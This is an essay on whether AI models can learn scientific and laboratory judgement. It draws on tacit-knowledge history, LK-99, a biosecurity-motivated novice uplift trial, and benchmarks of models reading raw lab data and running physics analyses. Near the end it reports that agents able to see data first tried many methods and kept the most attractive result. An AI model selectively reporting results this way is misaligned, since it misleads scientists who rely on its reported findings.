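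### Pork fat and patience

Almost thirty years later, Collins (2001) found a purer case and used it to separate secrecy from other kinds of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* examines attempts to measure how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating after being set ringing. Physicists express this as a quality factor, or Q, and wanted high-Q materials for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. For about 20 years a team in Moscow had reported values of up to 400 million, but until the summer of 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million. Some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures.

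To measure Q, the experimenter hangs the crystal from a loop of thread in a vacuum and watches the vibration fade. Any friction between crystal and thread drains energy and makes the result too low. A group at Glasgow University had been using steel piano wire. The Russians used fine silk, which they greased with pork fat or by running it across the bridge of the nose or behind an ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method and found that it worked with only some people's skin, and their notebook records one change of thread as a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

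They learned most of this from a member of the Moscow team who came to work in their laboratory. They also learned to be patient. Before, they would have been tempted to accept a Q if several runs in one morning gave the same value, but the visitor went on making tiny adjustments for days. In June 1999, after another week of joint work, they measured a Q of more than 100 million.

Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that pass between scientists through personal contact:

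| Kind of knowledge | Why nobody has written it down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The experimenter keeps it secret, or the journal has no room for it | How good a vacuum to use in trial runs |
| Mismatched salience | The two groups attend to different details, so neither knows what to ask or explain | How short to make the loop of thread |
| Ostensive | People have to see it or feel it | How much grease is enough |
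| Unrecognised | The experimenter does it without knowing that it matters | Which thread to hang the crystal from |
| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how | Speaking one's native language correctly |

People can eventually write down much of what the first four rows describe. Anyone who has read Collins's article knows about the ear grease, and presumably so does a language model trained on it. But somebody first had to notice that the grease mattered, and the article still can't give an exact amount to use. According to an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, scientists also have to adapt any written protocol to the place where they use it, since the water, equipment and reagents differ. A model can advise on these differences only if somebody tells it about them or it can measure them.

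### When nobody knows the right result

The laser builders knew they had succeeded when the laser worked. The Glasgow group knew roughly what value of Q to expect, and that mistakes nearly always make Q too low. The experimenter's regress starts when scientists disagree about the right result and so can't use it to judge the apparatus.

Collins's main example is the search for gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In the late 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large aluminium cylinders. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing, which could mean either that Weber was wrong or that their detectors weren't good enough. They tried to settle this by feeding artificial pulses of energy into the detectors to see which ones responded. Collins objected that this calibration works only if the pulses resemble real gravitational waves,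 which was part of the dispute.

Allan Franklin, a physicist who turned to the history and philosophy of science, replied that the physicists had good reasons for siding against Weber. Although the artificial pulses could not guarantee the right answer, the method used by Weber's critics picked them up more clearly than his own unusual method of analysis did. Several groups with different detectors had also failed to find any waves. Collins had relied mostly on interviews with the scientists and Franklin on their published papers, which may partly explain why Collins saw a negotiation where Franklin saw an argument from evidence.

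Franklin lists such checks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*. One is to see whether the apparatus shows an effect that ought to be there. For example, chemists who record the infrared spectrum of a substance mixed with oil should also see the oil's spectrum. Another is to rule out other explanations. When scientists reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings, they argued that faulty data transmission, the spacecraft's interaction with its surroundings, lightning and dust could not have produced the signal. Voyager 1 and Voyager 2 had also both recorded it. Franklin thinks these checks give good reasons to believe a result, but that no combination of them guarantees it is correct.

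His reply counts against the strong form of the regress, in which evidence alone can never end a dispute, and it fits what Collins says about tacit knowledge. Pinch, in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, points to a tension between Collins's realism about tacit knowledge and the constructivism of the regress. If experimental skill is real, some people have it and others don't, and one can look for it in experiments whose results nobody disputes. A group that can measure a known signal reliably has earned some trust when it looks for an unknown one.

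Still, Franklin's list doesn't specify which explanations scientists must rule out. The Voyager scientists had to think of lightning and dust themselves, and they could have missed something. A program can run a check once somebody has defined it, but deciding what to check depends on knowing what tends to go wrong in that kind of experiment.

### A temperature that a chemist recognised

In July 2023 a South Korean team announced that LK-99, a lead mineral with copper added, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Superconductors carry electric current with no resistance, and the best one then known at ordinary pressure worked only below about −140 °C. The team's strongest evidence was that the material's resistance dropped sharply as it cooled below about 105 °C. A video of a flake partly floating above a magnet got more public attention, but ordinary magnetism could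 explain the floating. An Indian group soon made its own samples and found no superconductivity.

Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois who specialises in copper sulfide, noticed that the team gave a precise temperature for the drop, 104.8 °C. "I was like, wait a minute, I know this temperature," he said in Nature's *How Science Sleuths Showed LK-99 Isn’t a Superconductor* (2023). Copper sulfide changes its structure at about 104 °C.

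Jain, in *Solving the LK-99 puzzle*, explains how he worked out the rest. The team had published its recipe as a chemical equation that did not balance. He balanced it:

$$5\,\mathrm{Pb_2SO_5}+6\,\mathrm{Cu_3P}\;\rightarrow\;\mathrm{Pb_9Cu(PO_4)_6O}+5\,\mathrm{Cu_2S}+\mathrm{Pb}+7\,\mathrm{Cu}$$

For every unit of the supposed superconductor, the recipe should also produce five units of copper sulfide, Cu₂S. The team's own X-ray measurements had shown copper sulfide in the sample.

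One difficulty was that the resistance of pure copper sulfide falls as it warms past 104 °C, whereas the resistance of LK-99 rose. Above that temperature, the copper ions in copper sulfide move almost as they would in a liquid and can carry current. Jain answered that the sample had probably been in contact with air. Oxygen leaves copper sulfide slightly short of copper, and this form conducts mainly through holes, which are missing electrons that behave like positive charges. When the copper ions become disordered, they get in the way of the holes, and the resistance rises. The Korean team had mentioned in an earlier paper that the quartz tube around its sample had broken.

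Zhu and colleagues then tested the explanation by heating some samples in a vacuum and others in air. The resistance changed in opposite directions, as expected if Jain was right. According to ScienceAlert, they also found that copper sulfide alone shows a sharp drop in resistance, and that their impure LK-99 never reached zero resistance. Jain says copper sulfide doesn't fully explain one of the original observations, the effect of a magnetic field. As with polywater, the measurements were largely real, but an impurity had produced them. Chemists raised a related objection later that year when they disputed the contents of samples from A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California that had announced dozens of new materials.

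LK-99 is a better example of domain judgement than of tacit knowledge. Researchers had described the transition in copper sulfide by 1951, and the recipe, the X-ray pattern and the broken tube were all in the Korean team's papers. A reader with no laboratory experience could have put these facts together. Jain's familiarity with one substance made an otherwise unremarkable number stand out. A language model may well have read all the same papers and still fail to connect them, much as some models solve a problem only after a one-sentence hint. The model's problem would then be failing to use written knowledge at the right moment, rather than lacking hands-on experience with the material.

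### A trial with 153 novices

If practical skill can't be learned from text, beginners who can question a well-informed language model should do little better in a laboratory than beginners who can't. Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested this in a laboratory that handles real samples because it was concerned that AI could help people misuse biology. Models were already doing very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a co-author of the trial writing for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems.

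*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Both groups could use the internet, including YouTube, but only one could also use the leading mid-2025 language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first had four hours of training in using such models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five standard laboratory tasks. The researchers gave them a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions or teacher. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

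The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions. Respondents to one survey had expected success rates of 27% with models and 12% without.

So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with language models did slightly better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Those with models also finished that task about six days sooner. When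 the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Some of what the participants reported fits the tacit-knowledge view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and a video can show how to hold something or what a healthy sample looks like. Between the second and eighth weeks, the participants with models also came to find them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped them.

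The results for individual tasks fit this view less well. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, although experts had expected this to be hard to learn without a teacher because it depends on sterile handling and judging cell health by eye. Language models also seemed to help most with this task. They were least useful in a task that required choosing the right DNA pieces and reagents on a computer before any laboratory work. In that task, 16% succeeded with models and 18% without, and Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong answers.

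### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, looked more closely at that task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They went through the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Of the 77 people with access to models, 60 had got as far as requesting materials, and the original study counted 56 of these requests as correct. Only 12 people completed the task, so 44 appeared to have made the right choices and then failed at the bench, as the tacit-knowledge view would predict.

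But many of the 56 had requested several sets of materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 33 people used the right materials, and four of those used an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did. The success rate for the practical part was therefore 41%, about twice the 21% calculated from all 56.

Many of the failures therefore began with a wrong decision that involved no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If all 60 people had started with the right materials and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, compared with the 18% who did so without models.

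That figure is probably too high, because the 29 people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. The reanalysis also doesn't show that bad advice explains why the two groups did equally well, since it re-examined only the people with models. The others may have made as many wrong choices on their own. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 17 still failed, so lack of practice could still account for many of the failures. Better answers from newer models are encouraging, but only another trial with people in a laboratory could show how much difference they make.

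The trial also tested only the easier part of what scientists learn at the bench. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, even unsupervised, but need years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. The novices followed established procedures towards a result the researchers had specified. They never had to decide whether a surprising result was a discovery or a fault, as the physicists who doubted Weber did. No experienced scientists attempted the tasks, so the trial didn't measure how far a novice with a model falls short of one.

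The evidence supports a modest version of the tacit-knowledge view. Written accounts of experiments leave out details that matter, sometimes because the writers don't know they matter, and people who rely on these accounts often fail. But more than half of the internet-only novices learned to grow cells without a teacher, so the evidence does not show that such knowledge can pass only from person to person.

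The trial also gives little evidence about what a model could do if it observed the experiment directly. The models received only what beginners chose to type or photograph, and beginners may not know which details are worth mentioning. Forty per cent of the people with access to models never uploaded a picture. But those who uploaded more pictures were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so better observation may not have been enough for the models of 2025.

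## The view that judgement can be learned from records and results

Optimists about AI in science treat judgement as skill at prediction. A chemist who discards a reading of 319 degrees for lead's melting point is predicting that a fresh sample of the same lead won't melt at 319. When Jain attributed the behaviour of LK-99 to copper sulfide, other researchers could test his explanation by heating samples with and without air. If judgement consists of such predictions, people can score it against later results, and developers can train a model on the scores. The model doesn't need to run experiments itself, because scientists have left papers, notebooks and data that show what they tried and what happened.

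Programs were learning from records and results long before language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Meta-DENDRAL, a Stanford program from the 1970s that used examples to learn rules for reading mass spectra, which chemists use to identify a molecule by weighing its fragments. The people in Polanyi's shock experiments also learned a rule from examples, though they couldn't state it.

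The Glasgow physicists' notebook contained some of the details that Collins found missing from published papers, such as whose grease was on the thread. A model trained on that notebook and the measured values of Q could learn that some people's grease works better, without learning why. It could not learn the effect of a detail that nobody had recorded.

### How a contest made protein structure checkable

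The optimists' best example is protein structure prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape can take months or years, so biologists had long wanted to compute it from the amino acid sequence. Many groups wrote programs to do this, but it was hard to tell which ones worked, because anyone could adjust a program until it reproduced the structures already known.

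In 1994 a group led by the biologist John Moult started a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), which takes place every two years. The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just worked out, or soon will, but have not made public. Teams send in their predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures. The main score is

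$$\text{GDT}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions after a program has aligned the two structures, and the other terms use limits of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. A prediction with 50% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all within 8 scores about 81.

CASP still depends on experiments, which are slow and subject to human error. But laboratories have already done these experiments for their own reasons, and CASP can use one measured structure to grade predictions from a hundred teams. Measurement errors are also usually small compared with errors in the predictions.

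In the 2020 CASP contest for predicting protein structures, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with an experiment. AlphaFold 2 beat every other team, including specialists who were free to correct their programs' answers by hand. Nobody had to write down what an experienced crystallographer knows, because Google DeepMind trained the system on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists started in 1971 and that held about 170,000 structures by then.

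AlphaFold also helped Andrei Lupas, a biologist in Tübingen, work out the structure of a microbe's protein. His group had failed for about ten years to interpret their X-ray data on it. With AlphaFold's prediction as a starting point, they had the structure in half an hour.

### Why rough answers can be enough

One wrong step invalidates a proof, but a predicted structure with one misplaced loop may still be useful to a drug designer. Partial credit also helps in training, as Singh argued.

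Noisy records are also more useful when a rough answer is enough. Suppose 15 independent studies ask whether a drug raises or lowers blood pressure, and each has a 70% chance of getting the direction right. The majority will be right about 95% of the time, so a model that has learned from all 15 can be more reliable than any one of them. This works only if the studies make different mistakes; if all 15 used the same faulty blood pressure cuff, the majority would be wrong too.

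### Neuroscientists against language models

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested whether language models had picked up patterns of this kind from scientific text. Their benchmark, BrainBench, has 200 questions that neuroscientists wrote from abstracts published in the Journal of Neuroscience in 2023. Each question shows a real abstract and an altered version with the same background and methods but a different result, for example with the roles of two brain regions swapped. The task is to pick the real abstract, and guessing gives 50%.

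The researchers didn't ask the models which version they preferred. They measured perplexity, which is how surprising a model finds a text on average:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

In this formula, p is the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment, given those before it, and t is the total number of words and fragments. A model that gave each one a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

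The language models answered 81.4% of the questions correctly on average, and the 171 neuroscientists 63.4%. The human score rose to 66.2% when only answers from the fifth of experts who said they knew most about a question's topic were counted. Models with only 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), small by today's standards, did about as well as larger ones. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they must have been using the background and methods too.

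The real abstracts might have been in the models' training data. Luo and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by comparing each text's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. The Gettysburg Address looked memorised, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. This check is limited, because scientific articles known to be in some models' training data didn't look memorised either. A better check was to train a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out the test items and all preprints, and that model still beat the experts.

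The right answer in BrainBench is the result that a journal published, which may be false. A model that had learned what neuroscientists tend to report would score well even where they tend to be wrong. Models also don't seem to need to read text as humans do to score well. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes models trained on scientific text in reverse order that also did very well on BrainBench. Optimists can take this as further evidence that patterns in the scientific record are enough to learn judgement from, but it doesn't show whether such a model could explain why a result was likely.

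In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) combined the answers of neuroscientists and models on 100 similar questions, giving more weight to confident answers. The neuroscientists scored lower than the models on their own, but adding one improved every team of models because the people and models got different questions wrong. When the researchers ignored how confident each team member was, adding a neuroscientist no longer reliably helped.

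### A harder test of prediction

Choosing between two finished abstracts is easier than predicting what an experiment will show. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The questions came from papers published after March 2025, later than the models' training data, and web search was switched off. Some questions were multiple choice, some asked for an explanation and some asked for a number. A number counted as correct if it fell within a range that experts considered reasonable.

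The models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly. Scientists answering questions in their own subfields got about 20% right, but they could tell which questions they could answer. They got about 5% right when they thought nobody could predict the outcome without running the experiment, and about 80% when they thought it very predictable. The models got around 20% right however predictable they rated the outcome. They also did better on the questions that the scientists had rated predictable, so the scientists' ratings were a better guide to which of the models' answers to trust than the models' own ratings.

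On BrainBench, by contrast, the models were more accurate when they were more confident. One likely reason is that Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from the gap in perplexity, while Sehwag and colleagues asked each model to rate its own confidence from 1 to 5. A model may contain useful information about its reliability that its ratings reflect poorly. Developers can also train models to make better-calibrated forecasts.

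The models tested in SciPredict, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the strongest. A fair retest with newer models would need newer experiments, since those models may have been trained on the papers that contain the answers to SciPredict's questions.

### The missing failures

Scientists seldom publish experiments that didn't work. Suppose chemists attempt 100 syntheses by a new method and 20 succeed. They publish 18 of the successes and 4 of the 80 failures. The published success rate is 82%, although the actual rate is 20%. A model trained on the literature would learn the 82% rate, and training it on more papers with the same bias wouldn't correct the error. BrainBench could not reveal the error either, because its questions also come from the published literature.

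Old laboratory notebooks can fill some of the gap in records of failed experiments. In 2016 chemists at Haverford College in Pennsylvania trained a program to predict which conditions would produce crystals, using nearly 4,000 reactions from their laboratory's notebooks. Many of these reactions had failed, and the program could not have learned the limits of what works from successes alone. With ingredients that nobody had tried before, the conditions it recommended worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that chemists chose from experience.

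Periodic Labs gives the lack of published failures as one of its main reasons for building its own laboratory. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, founded the company with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had led materials and chemistry research at Google DeepMind. In its launch statement, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), the company promises "valuable negative results which are seldom published".

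Fedus also complained about noise in published data in an interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*. An engineer at Periodic had found published values of one physical property that differed by many orders of magnitude. A model trained on them could only reproduce the spread, and someone would have to run an experiment to find out which were right. The interviewer was a partner at the venture capital firm that led Periodic's $300 million funding round. Periodic also has a commercial reason to say public data are not enough, since it is producing private data.

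### What AI companies want to add

Periodic's laboratory mixes powders and heats them to make new materials, and the company uses the measurements as a training reward. According to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), it records the hypothesis, procedure and result together, because Fedus considers old data almost useless when nobody knows what they were for. Periodic first asked its scientists to wear cameras as they worked, but they didn't like it, so they now make voice notes and upload their notebooks. In September 2026 the company released Periodic Neon, a model for interpreting X-ray diffraction patterns, which show how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. The model beat GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic had built, but the comparison didn't include crystallographers.

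Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) accepts part of the tacit-knowledge view, conceding that language models lack the craft "that lets a scientist coax a cell line into growing". The company expects laboratories to supply some of this craft by giving agents their old notebooks and "skills", text files of instructions for particular tasks. It also wants models that can tell when they don't know something, and points out that scientists value AlphaFold partly because it reports its confidence in each part of a prediction. Google DeepMind develops agents for scientists, so it too gains if readers believe these gaps can be closed.

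*Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes a more basic problem with retrieving data. In a test, agents including Claude, GPT and Edison Scientific's Edison Analysis had to fetch genetic sequences from a public database of viruses. Even the strongest were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Luebbert argues that databases should become easier for agents to use.

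Several companies are connecting models to automated laboratories. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, OpenAI worked with Ginkgo Bioworks, which builds such laboratories, on a system in which a model designs biology experiments and revises them after seeing the results. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* reports that agents working with laboratory robots found molecules that bind tightly to proteins involved in cancer. Lila's *Building the agent driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo Agent Toolkit* promises that every hypothesis will be graded against real-world results.

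In practice, the grade comes from an instrument, and somebody has to choose what it measures. Cubuk called Periodic's reward "hard to hack" because it comes from real measurements. But a system rewarded for a sharp drop in electrical resistance near room temperature would have counted LK-99 as a success. Requiring zero resistance would have excluded it, but the company would have to foresee each such mistake or have people check the results that look best. Zitnik proposes that scientists choose the experiments and AI keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it, which would at least preserve the failures.

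### What the three views predict

By relying on new experiments, the companies have moved closer to the other two views. They accept that a model has to learn partly from practice, which is slow and expensive. The views still lead to different expectations about what models can do:

| Task | If science has no cheap and final check | If people learn judgement at the bench | If models can learn it from records and results |
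|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Models do well where an agreed answer exists and poorly where experts disagree | Models handle clean data but misread raw data that a practised eye would recognise | Models match experts wherever there is a large archive of examples |
| Weighing data | Models stay overconfident, because few of their conclusions ever get a clear verdict | Models trust published methods that practitioners know to be unreliable | Models become well calibrated once developers score their predictions |
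| Choosing experiments | Models improve where results arrive within hours, but not where they take years | Models propose experiments that look sensible on paper and fail in the laboratory | Models improve steadily as they see the results of their own choices |
| Noticing faults | Models miss faults that also corrupt the measurements used to reward them | Models do worst here, and more reading hardly helps | Models do badly until they have seen enough failed experiments, then catch up |

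All three views predict that current models will be poor at noticing faults, so a low score on that task would not favour any of them. A better test would be to train a model on thousands of failed runs with known causes, and then compare it with experienced scientists on data from an instrument that neither had seen before.

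## Can models read raw laboratory data?

Raw data are the unedited output of an instrument or camera. For a paper, scientists choose their clearest image, crop it and label it, but a photograph taken at the bench may be blurred or show a failed experiment. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that tests built from published figures can miss the ambiguity of raw images.

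A model can go wrong with raw data by misperceiving an image, choosing the wrong analysis, or ignoring context, such as which sample came from which experiment. Developers would need a different remedy for each failure, so they need to know which ones are common.

OpenAI released a test of this kind, BioBasicsBench, in November 2026. It has 100 tasks from routine work in a wet lab, a laboratory that handles real samples. According to Sina's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), OpenAI built it with Ligo, a biotechnology company that designs enzymes, and took the gels, plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings from real experiments. The model has to interpret the data, find errors and decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a conclusion. At a high reasoning-effort setting, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. These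 scores don't show how the models compare with biologists.

### Two mistakes by GPT-6 Astra

One recorded mistake comes from colony PCR, which biologists use to find out which bacterial colonies have taken up a piece of DNA. They copy a stretch of DNA from each colony and run the copies through a gel, where shorter copies travel further. The copies from each colony form a band, whose position shows their length. Suppose the stretch is 400 letters long without the new piece, and the piece adds 800. A colony that has taken up the piece should give a band at 1,200 letters.

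In this task GPT-6 Astra correctly told two patterns of bands apart but matched them to the wrong experiments, so it picked the wrong colony. A band at 1,200 letters means success in an experiment that adds 800 letters but failure in one that adds 300. Only the record of which sample went into which lane of the gel shows which experiment the band belongs to.

The other mistake was perceptual. When GPT-6 Astra counted the colonies on a plate, its total was about 12% above the reference count because it missed some colonies and marked some empty places as colonies. These two kinds of error partly cancel out in the total. For example, a model that misses 10 of 100 colonies and adds 22 that don't exist makes 32 mistakes, but its total of 112 is only 12% too high.

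An error of 12% hardly matters for some purposes, because plates made from the same culture already differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the count, or 10 colonies for a count of 100. But if the model overcounts every time, counting more plates won't remove the error. A robot using the model's list to pick colonies would also sometimes find no colony at a listed location.

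### Chemists and models on the same questions

*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 756 questions on organic synthesis and materials science, which 22 people with laboratory experience wrote from real laboratory materials. Each question includes a photograph, spectrum or other record with some background, and requires a judgement, such as what has gone wrong or what to do next. Li, Liu and colleagues tested eight models and also gave some of the questions to people. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the eight, graded every answer from 0 to 3 against a rubric for that question, without being told whose answer it was. When experts regraded about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's answers, their average for each category was within 1.4 percentage points of the automatic average.

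The models scored between 28.8% and 45.8% on the full set, with Claude Opus 4.7 highest. Five undergraduates and five people at PhD level answered 100 of the organic synthesis questions. The undergraduates averaged 31.0% and the PhD group 45.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 43.5% on the same questions. With only five people in the PhD group, its lead of about two points over these models is weak evidence of a real difference, and newer models may well have closed the gap.

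Trained chemists averaged 46%, so a model score of 44% is less poor than it seems. Most other tests of raw data have no human baseline, so a low score on one of them doesn't by itself show that models are worse than scientists.

To test whether the models used the pictures, Li and colleagues swapped each picture for one from a different question of the same type. The average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. The models therefore depended heavily on the right picture, but they still earned about half as many points with the wrong one, presumably from the written background and general knowledge of chemistry.

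Experts then classified the mistakes of the three best models. In 40.0% of them, the model misread the evidence, for example by overlooking a clue or failing to use it. In another 35.8%, it gave an explanation or recommendation that didn't fit the situation, and in 7.3% it applied a common laboratory rule to a case that required something else.

In one case, the model misread a thin-layer chromatography plate. In this technique, a chemist puts small spots of a mixture on a coated plate, and a solvent climbs the plate, carrying different substances different distances. The model attributed the poor result to badly applied spots and too much sample. The experts saw that the spots were fine and that the substances had not separated properly because the solvent had the wrong polarity. A chemist who followed the model's diagnosis would have applied less of the mixture and got another poor separation.

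In another case, a chemist wanted to analyse a reaction mixture of liquid and solid. The right method was to stir the mixture, take a sample containing both, and dissolve it in methanol. The model recommended spinning or filtering out the solid and analysing the clear liquid. This would have thrown away part of what the chemist wanted to measure, although removing solids is often sensible because they can block an instrument.

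All eight models did worst on questions about melting points, scoring between 7% and 22%. Even this simple measurement takes practised judgement, as in the earlier example of the lead.

### Images too large to look at

Many microscope recordings are too large for a model to read directly, so an agent has to examine them by writing code or operating image software. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) recreates 16 image analyses of this kind from published biology papers, using 13.9 gigabytes of images in total. The agent receives the raw images and a biologist's request, and a program compares the agent's output with the published result. A separate score covers the quality of the agent's methods and records.

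Agents did well on routine two-dimensional microscope images. The best agents scored between 0.85 and 0.96 out of 1 on three easy tasks, including counting cells, according to Sina's *AI能自己做显微镜图像分析了吗？* (2026). On some tasks that added a third dimension or a sequence over time, no agent scored above 0.19. Agents built for biology did no better than general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

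In one of the hard tasks, agents had to count bright spots of a tumour protein in three-dimensional images of cell nuclei under three conditions. Codex used a standard procedure, finding the nuclei and then looking for peaks of brightness within them. It ranked the three conditions correctly but reported only about one-thirtieth of the spots. It had set the brightness threshold so high that it counted isolated droplets but missed the dense clusters that made up most of the total, and it never checked the threshold against the images. The procedure was otherwise reasonable, and the result would have been good enough for someone who needed only the ranking.

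Reading the agent's report would not have exposed this kind of mistake. A cell biologist working with Pan and colleagues rated the methods used in 20 runs without regard to the final answer. Five of the runs had failed almost completely, yet their methods scored between 0.74 and 0.82. Across all 20 runs, the ratings barely correlated with whether the results were right.

The agents were also inconsistent. Pan and colleagues ran every agent three times on every task, and in 40% of cases the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2. More detailed instructions from an expert barely changed the average score, because they helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The score for tracking bacteria rose from 0.32 to 0.94, while the score for counting cells fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Missing know-how therefore explains only some of the failures.

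### Taking a measurement and analysing it

Physicists often have to collect data before they can interpret them. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) graded AI agents on these two skills separately, using 37 tasks from condensed-matter physics, the study of solids and similar materials. They built virtual instruments from recordings of real experiments. When an agent sets a voltage or a magnetic field, the instrument returns the value the original researchers measured, or an estimate from neighbouring values.

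For example, one task is to find the temperature at which a very thin film becomes superconducting. The agent passes a range of currents I through the film at several temperatures, records the voltage V, and fits the relation

$$V\propto I^{a}$$

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope a. In an ordinary conductor a is 1, which is Ohm's law. For a film like this one, theory puts the transition at the temperature where a equals 3. If the slope were 3.4 at 4.0 kelvin and 2.6 at 4.2 kelvin, the agent should report a transition temperature of about 4.1 kelvin. An agent could record every voltage correctly and still get the wrong temperature by using the condition for a different kind of superconductor.

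Cai and colleagues tested ten agents, each a combination of model and software, five times on every task, for a total of 1,850 runs. A language model graded the results against a rubric. The agents met 70% to 83% of the criteria for measurement, such as finding the instruments and taking a suitable range of readings, but only 28% to 46% of the criteria for analysis, such as choosing the right formula and extracting the right quantity. Errors in operating the instruments accounted for about 1.5% of the lost points, and errors in quantitative analysis for about 36%.

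The researchers then gave the agents clean data and asked only for the analysis. Claude Opus 4.6 met 79% of the analysis criteria, up from 46%, and GPT-5.3-Codex met 81%, up from 44%. Across all the configurations compared, clean data closed about two thirds of the gap between measurement and analysis. The agents evidently knew more physics than their first scores reflected, but often failed to apply it at the end of a long session. Some of the improvement may also have come from replacing poor or incomplete data, because the experiment substituted clean data for the agents' own readings as well as sparing them the work of taking measurements.

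The models tested were several generations old by the time the study appeared, and no physicists took the same tests. The virtual instruments also leave out drift and much of the noise of real equipment, so they probably make measurement look easier than it is.

### Archives from particle colliders

Particle physicists have published large archives of collision data, and agents can already carry out long analyses of them. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026), Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues gave Claude Code data from ALEPH and DELPHI, two experiments at CERN's former electron–positron collider, and from CMS, at the Large Hadron Collider. They also gave it written guidance on how physicists run an analysis and let it search earlier papers. Given a short request, the agent chose which collisions to keep, estimated the background, worked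 out the uncertainties and wrote a paper.

One analysis looked for Higgs bosons decaying into pairs of tau particles, a decay that physicists had already established. Another used the old electron–positron data to measure the Lund plane, a map of the energy and angle of each split as a spray of particles branches. According to Moreno and colleagues, nobody had made this measurement with electron–positron collisions before.

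Physicists usually settle the details of an analysis on simulated collisions before they look at the part of the real data that contains the answer, a step they call unblinding. This order prevents an analyst from trying many methods and keeping the one with the most attractive result, as agents did in the studies where they could see the data first. Moreno and colleagues had other agents review the work at each stage and reserved a human decision for unblinding.

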